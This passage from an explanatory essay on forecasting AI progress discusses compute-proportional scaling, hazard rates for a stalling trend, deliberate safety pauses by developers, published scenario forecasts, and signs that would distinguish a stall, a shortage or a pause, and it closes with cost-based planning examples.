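The delays could be longer still. The largest models in both families did slightly worse than the straight line implied, which may mean that returns to computing power are falling. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

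These forecasts are already out of date. The trend behind them would have produced a one-week time horizon in about 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level in 2026. This faster progress counts against strict proportionality. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months instead of seven, which in this model requires computing power to grow much faster than before, but METR found no such change in training compute at Anthropic. The faster progress doesn't show that slower growth in computing power would be harmless, because the projected slowdown had not begun by 2026.

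The model also assumes that algorithms can't improve without more computing power, which rules out a software-only singularity. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that could replace researchers might change the result much more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers had expected slower growth in computing power to have a milder effect, because companies short of chips would invest more in algorithms.

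Proportionality is still a useful cautious assumption. In the earlier example, the milestone needs four more years of trend. If progress slows to half speed after two years, the remaining progress takes four years instead of two, and the milestone arrives after six. The trend also has two more years in which to fail. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, its chance of surviving until the milestone falls from 81% to 74%. At 15%, it falls from 52% to 38%, which is below half, so the median forecast now depends on how long a stall would last. A foreseeable slowdown and an unseen limit together can delay the forecast date much more than either would alone.

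### Pauses that developers chose

AI developers also held back deliberately in 2026. Besides withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons. These decisions are weak evidence about the technique's limits, since a company can find a model unsafe while its abilities are still improving quickly.

A pause mainly delays later results. If development stops for four months and resumes at the old pace, every later milestone arrives four months late. At the recent rate, the time horizon doubles once in that period. The delay may be shorter if researchers keep working and new chips arrive during the pause. The length of an open-ended pause, however, depends on competitors, governments and whether anyone finds adequate safeguards.

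Forecasters need to give deliberate pauses their own probability. Because of these pauses, they also need to specify whether a milestone means the first success inside a company or the first model the public can use.

### How published forecasts treat a stall

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, continued progress and a rapid acceleration as plausible. Both lists can help a government prepare for each case, but neither gives probabilities, so nobody can later score them as forecasts. Bengio estimated in 2023 that superhuman AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, a range wide enough to include a stall of several years.

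In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for probabilities. On average, they gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, 28% to slow progress, and the rest to a scenario in between. In the slow scenario, AI becomes a useful assistant but does not transform society. AI could keep improving throughout that scenario, so the 28% is not the chance of a stall.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts with a model in which slower input growth delays progress and automated research speeds it up. In its forecasts, a possible stall appears mainly as a long tail of late dates. As in the hazard-rate example, the forecast is easy to misread from the median alone.

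Other forecasters make claims about a single technique. Toby Ord, for example, expects reinforcement learning to run into the budget constraint described in the first section. In October 2025 he argued that developers had increased the computing power used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that they could not afford another increase of that size. If he is right, one source of recent gains is nearly exhausted, but others could replace it.

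Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. A forecaster who accepts his view still has to estimate when such systems would work. Progress could stall for a long time, or hardly at all if those systems are ready before language models stop improving.

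### Would developers find a successor?

Readers of Astral Codex Ten discuss Scott Alexander's argument that a stall might be short. While scaling works, companies have little reason to put their full effort into finding a different technique. If it stopped working, they would all start looking at once, with far more money and researchers than the field has ever had.

The history of other technologies gives this some support, since engineers have often removed a constraint soon after it began to block them. But effort doesn't guarantee a solution by any particular date. Turbo codes came 22 years after the "coding is dead" talk, and some techniques never got a successor that anyone would pay for.

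Some readers object that it may be impossible to add the missing ability to today's models. They cite the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that imitating human text cannot produce continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge during use. Current models mostly stop learning before their release. On this view, developers would have to train a different kind of system from the start, and no one can predict how long that would take. Another reader replies that developers already use methods other than imitation, such as reinforcement learning, and that models lack continual learning mainly because it would be impractical to provide. A company would have to maintain a separate copy of the model for each customer, then start again with every new version.

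The argument also assumes that funding for the search would continue. If progress stalled because investors had lost confidence, research budgets would shrink when they were most needed. Companies are already searching, so a stall might add less effort than the argument implies.

A forecaster can express all this as uncertainty about the length of a stall. In the earlier example of an eight-year milestone with a hazard rate of 15%, the median wait was 18 years because the stall lasted ten. If companies found a successor in three years, the median wait would be 11 years.

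### Signs that would separate the cases

A flat chart could reflect a shortage, a limit or a deliberate pause. The table shows how four measures should move in each case.

| Sign | Progress continues | Inputs run short | Technique nears its limit | Developers hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' computing power | Keeps growing fast | Slows before results do | Keeps growing at first | Keeps growing at first |
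| Gain from ten times the training compute | As before | As before | Shrinks | As before |
| Scores of unreleased models | Keep rising | Rise more slowly | Flatten | Rise until training stops |
| Scores of public models | Keep rising | Rise more slowly | Flatten | Flatten |

The second row is the most informative about a technique's limit, but outsiders rarely see the data. They can more easily watch three other signs:

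- **Success on a fixed sample of real tasks.** If a company gives each new model the same research tasks, success should rise while progress continues and stay level in a stall.
- **The cost of borrowing.** On $34.5 billion of loans for Anthropic's chips, Epoch AI reports interest of 5.75% on most of the debt that the chip company Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. This gap should widen if lenders begin to doubt Anthropic's growth, and narrow if they become more confident. It also reflects who gets repaid first.
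- **Skills that carry over.** Training on games, code and simulations should increasingly help with messy tasks such as booking travel if progress is broadening. If the gains stay within the training tasks, benchmarks could keep rising while practical ability stalls.

A sign of a stall should change a forecast more if it rarely appears without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a stall has begun. Eight months later, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is nine points below its trend. If such a shortfall would occur in 60% of stalls but only 5% of the time otherwise, the chance of a stall rises to 68%. Had there been no shortfall, it would have fallen to 7%.

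The third sign comes from Cotra and Narayanan, who disagree about how much warning there would be before a sudden jump in AI's abilities or effects. Narayanan expects gradual change because AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and data come in slowly. He thinks a lack of warning would most likely mean people had measured too little. Cotra worries that companies could train a very general system almost entirely on simulated tasks and their own internal work, so the rest of the world would notice only late.

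Narayanan and Cotra agree on several observations that would count against Narayanan's view. One would be an agent that reliably plans a wedding or does someone's shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. On either view, slow adoption is a poor sign of a plateau, because businesses would adopt AI gradually under Narayanan's view even while its abilities improved quickly, and under Cotra's a quiet period in public products could come just before a jump.

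### Planning for both cases

When forecasters can't rule out either a stall or continued progress, the best plan depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a government could prepare for the four-year milestone for $1 billion, and would lose $5 billion if it didn't prepare and the milestone arrived on time. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an on-time arrival is above 20%. Both hazard rates in the example put that chance well above 20%, so the government doesn't need to settle which rate is right.

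A bet on continued progress has a different threshold. Suppose an investor spends $1 billion on a project that returns $1.5 billion if the trend lasts four years and nothing otherwise. To expect a profit, the investor needs the trend to have more than a 67% chance of lasting that long. The project is worthwhile at an annual hazard rate of 5% but not at 15%. It can therefore be reasonable, under the same uncertainty, to prepare for rapid progress but not to bet money on it.

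Many plans can also proceed in steps. The lenders behind Anthropic's chips expect to release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic has leased the chips for five years. The initial building lease at one of its data centres runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. A school system could revise its computing courses every two years instead of committing to a ten-year curriculum, and a safety agency could hire a small team now and agree on the test results that would trigger further hiring.
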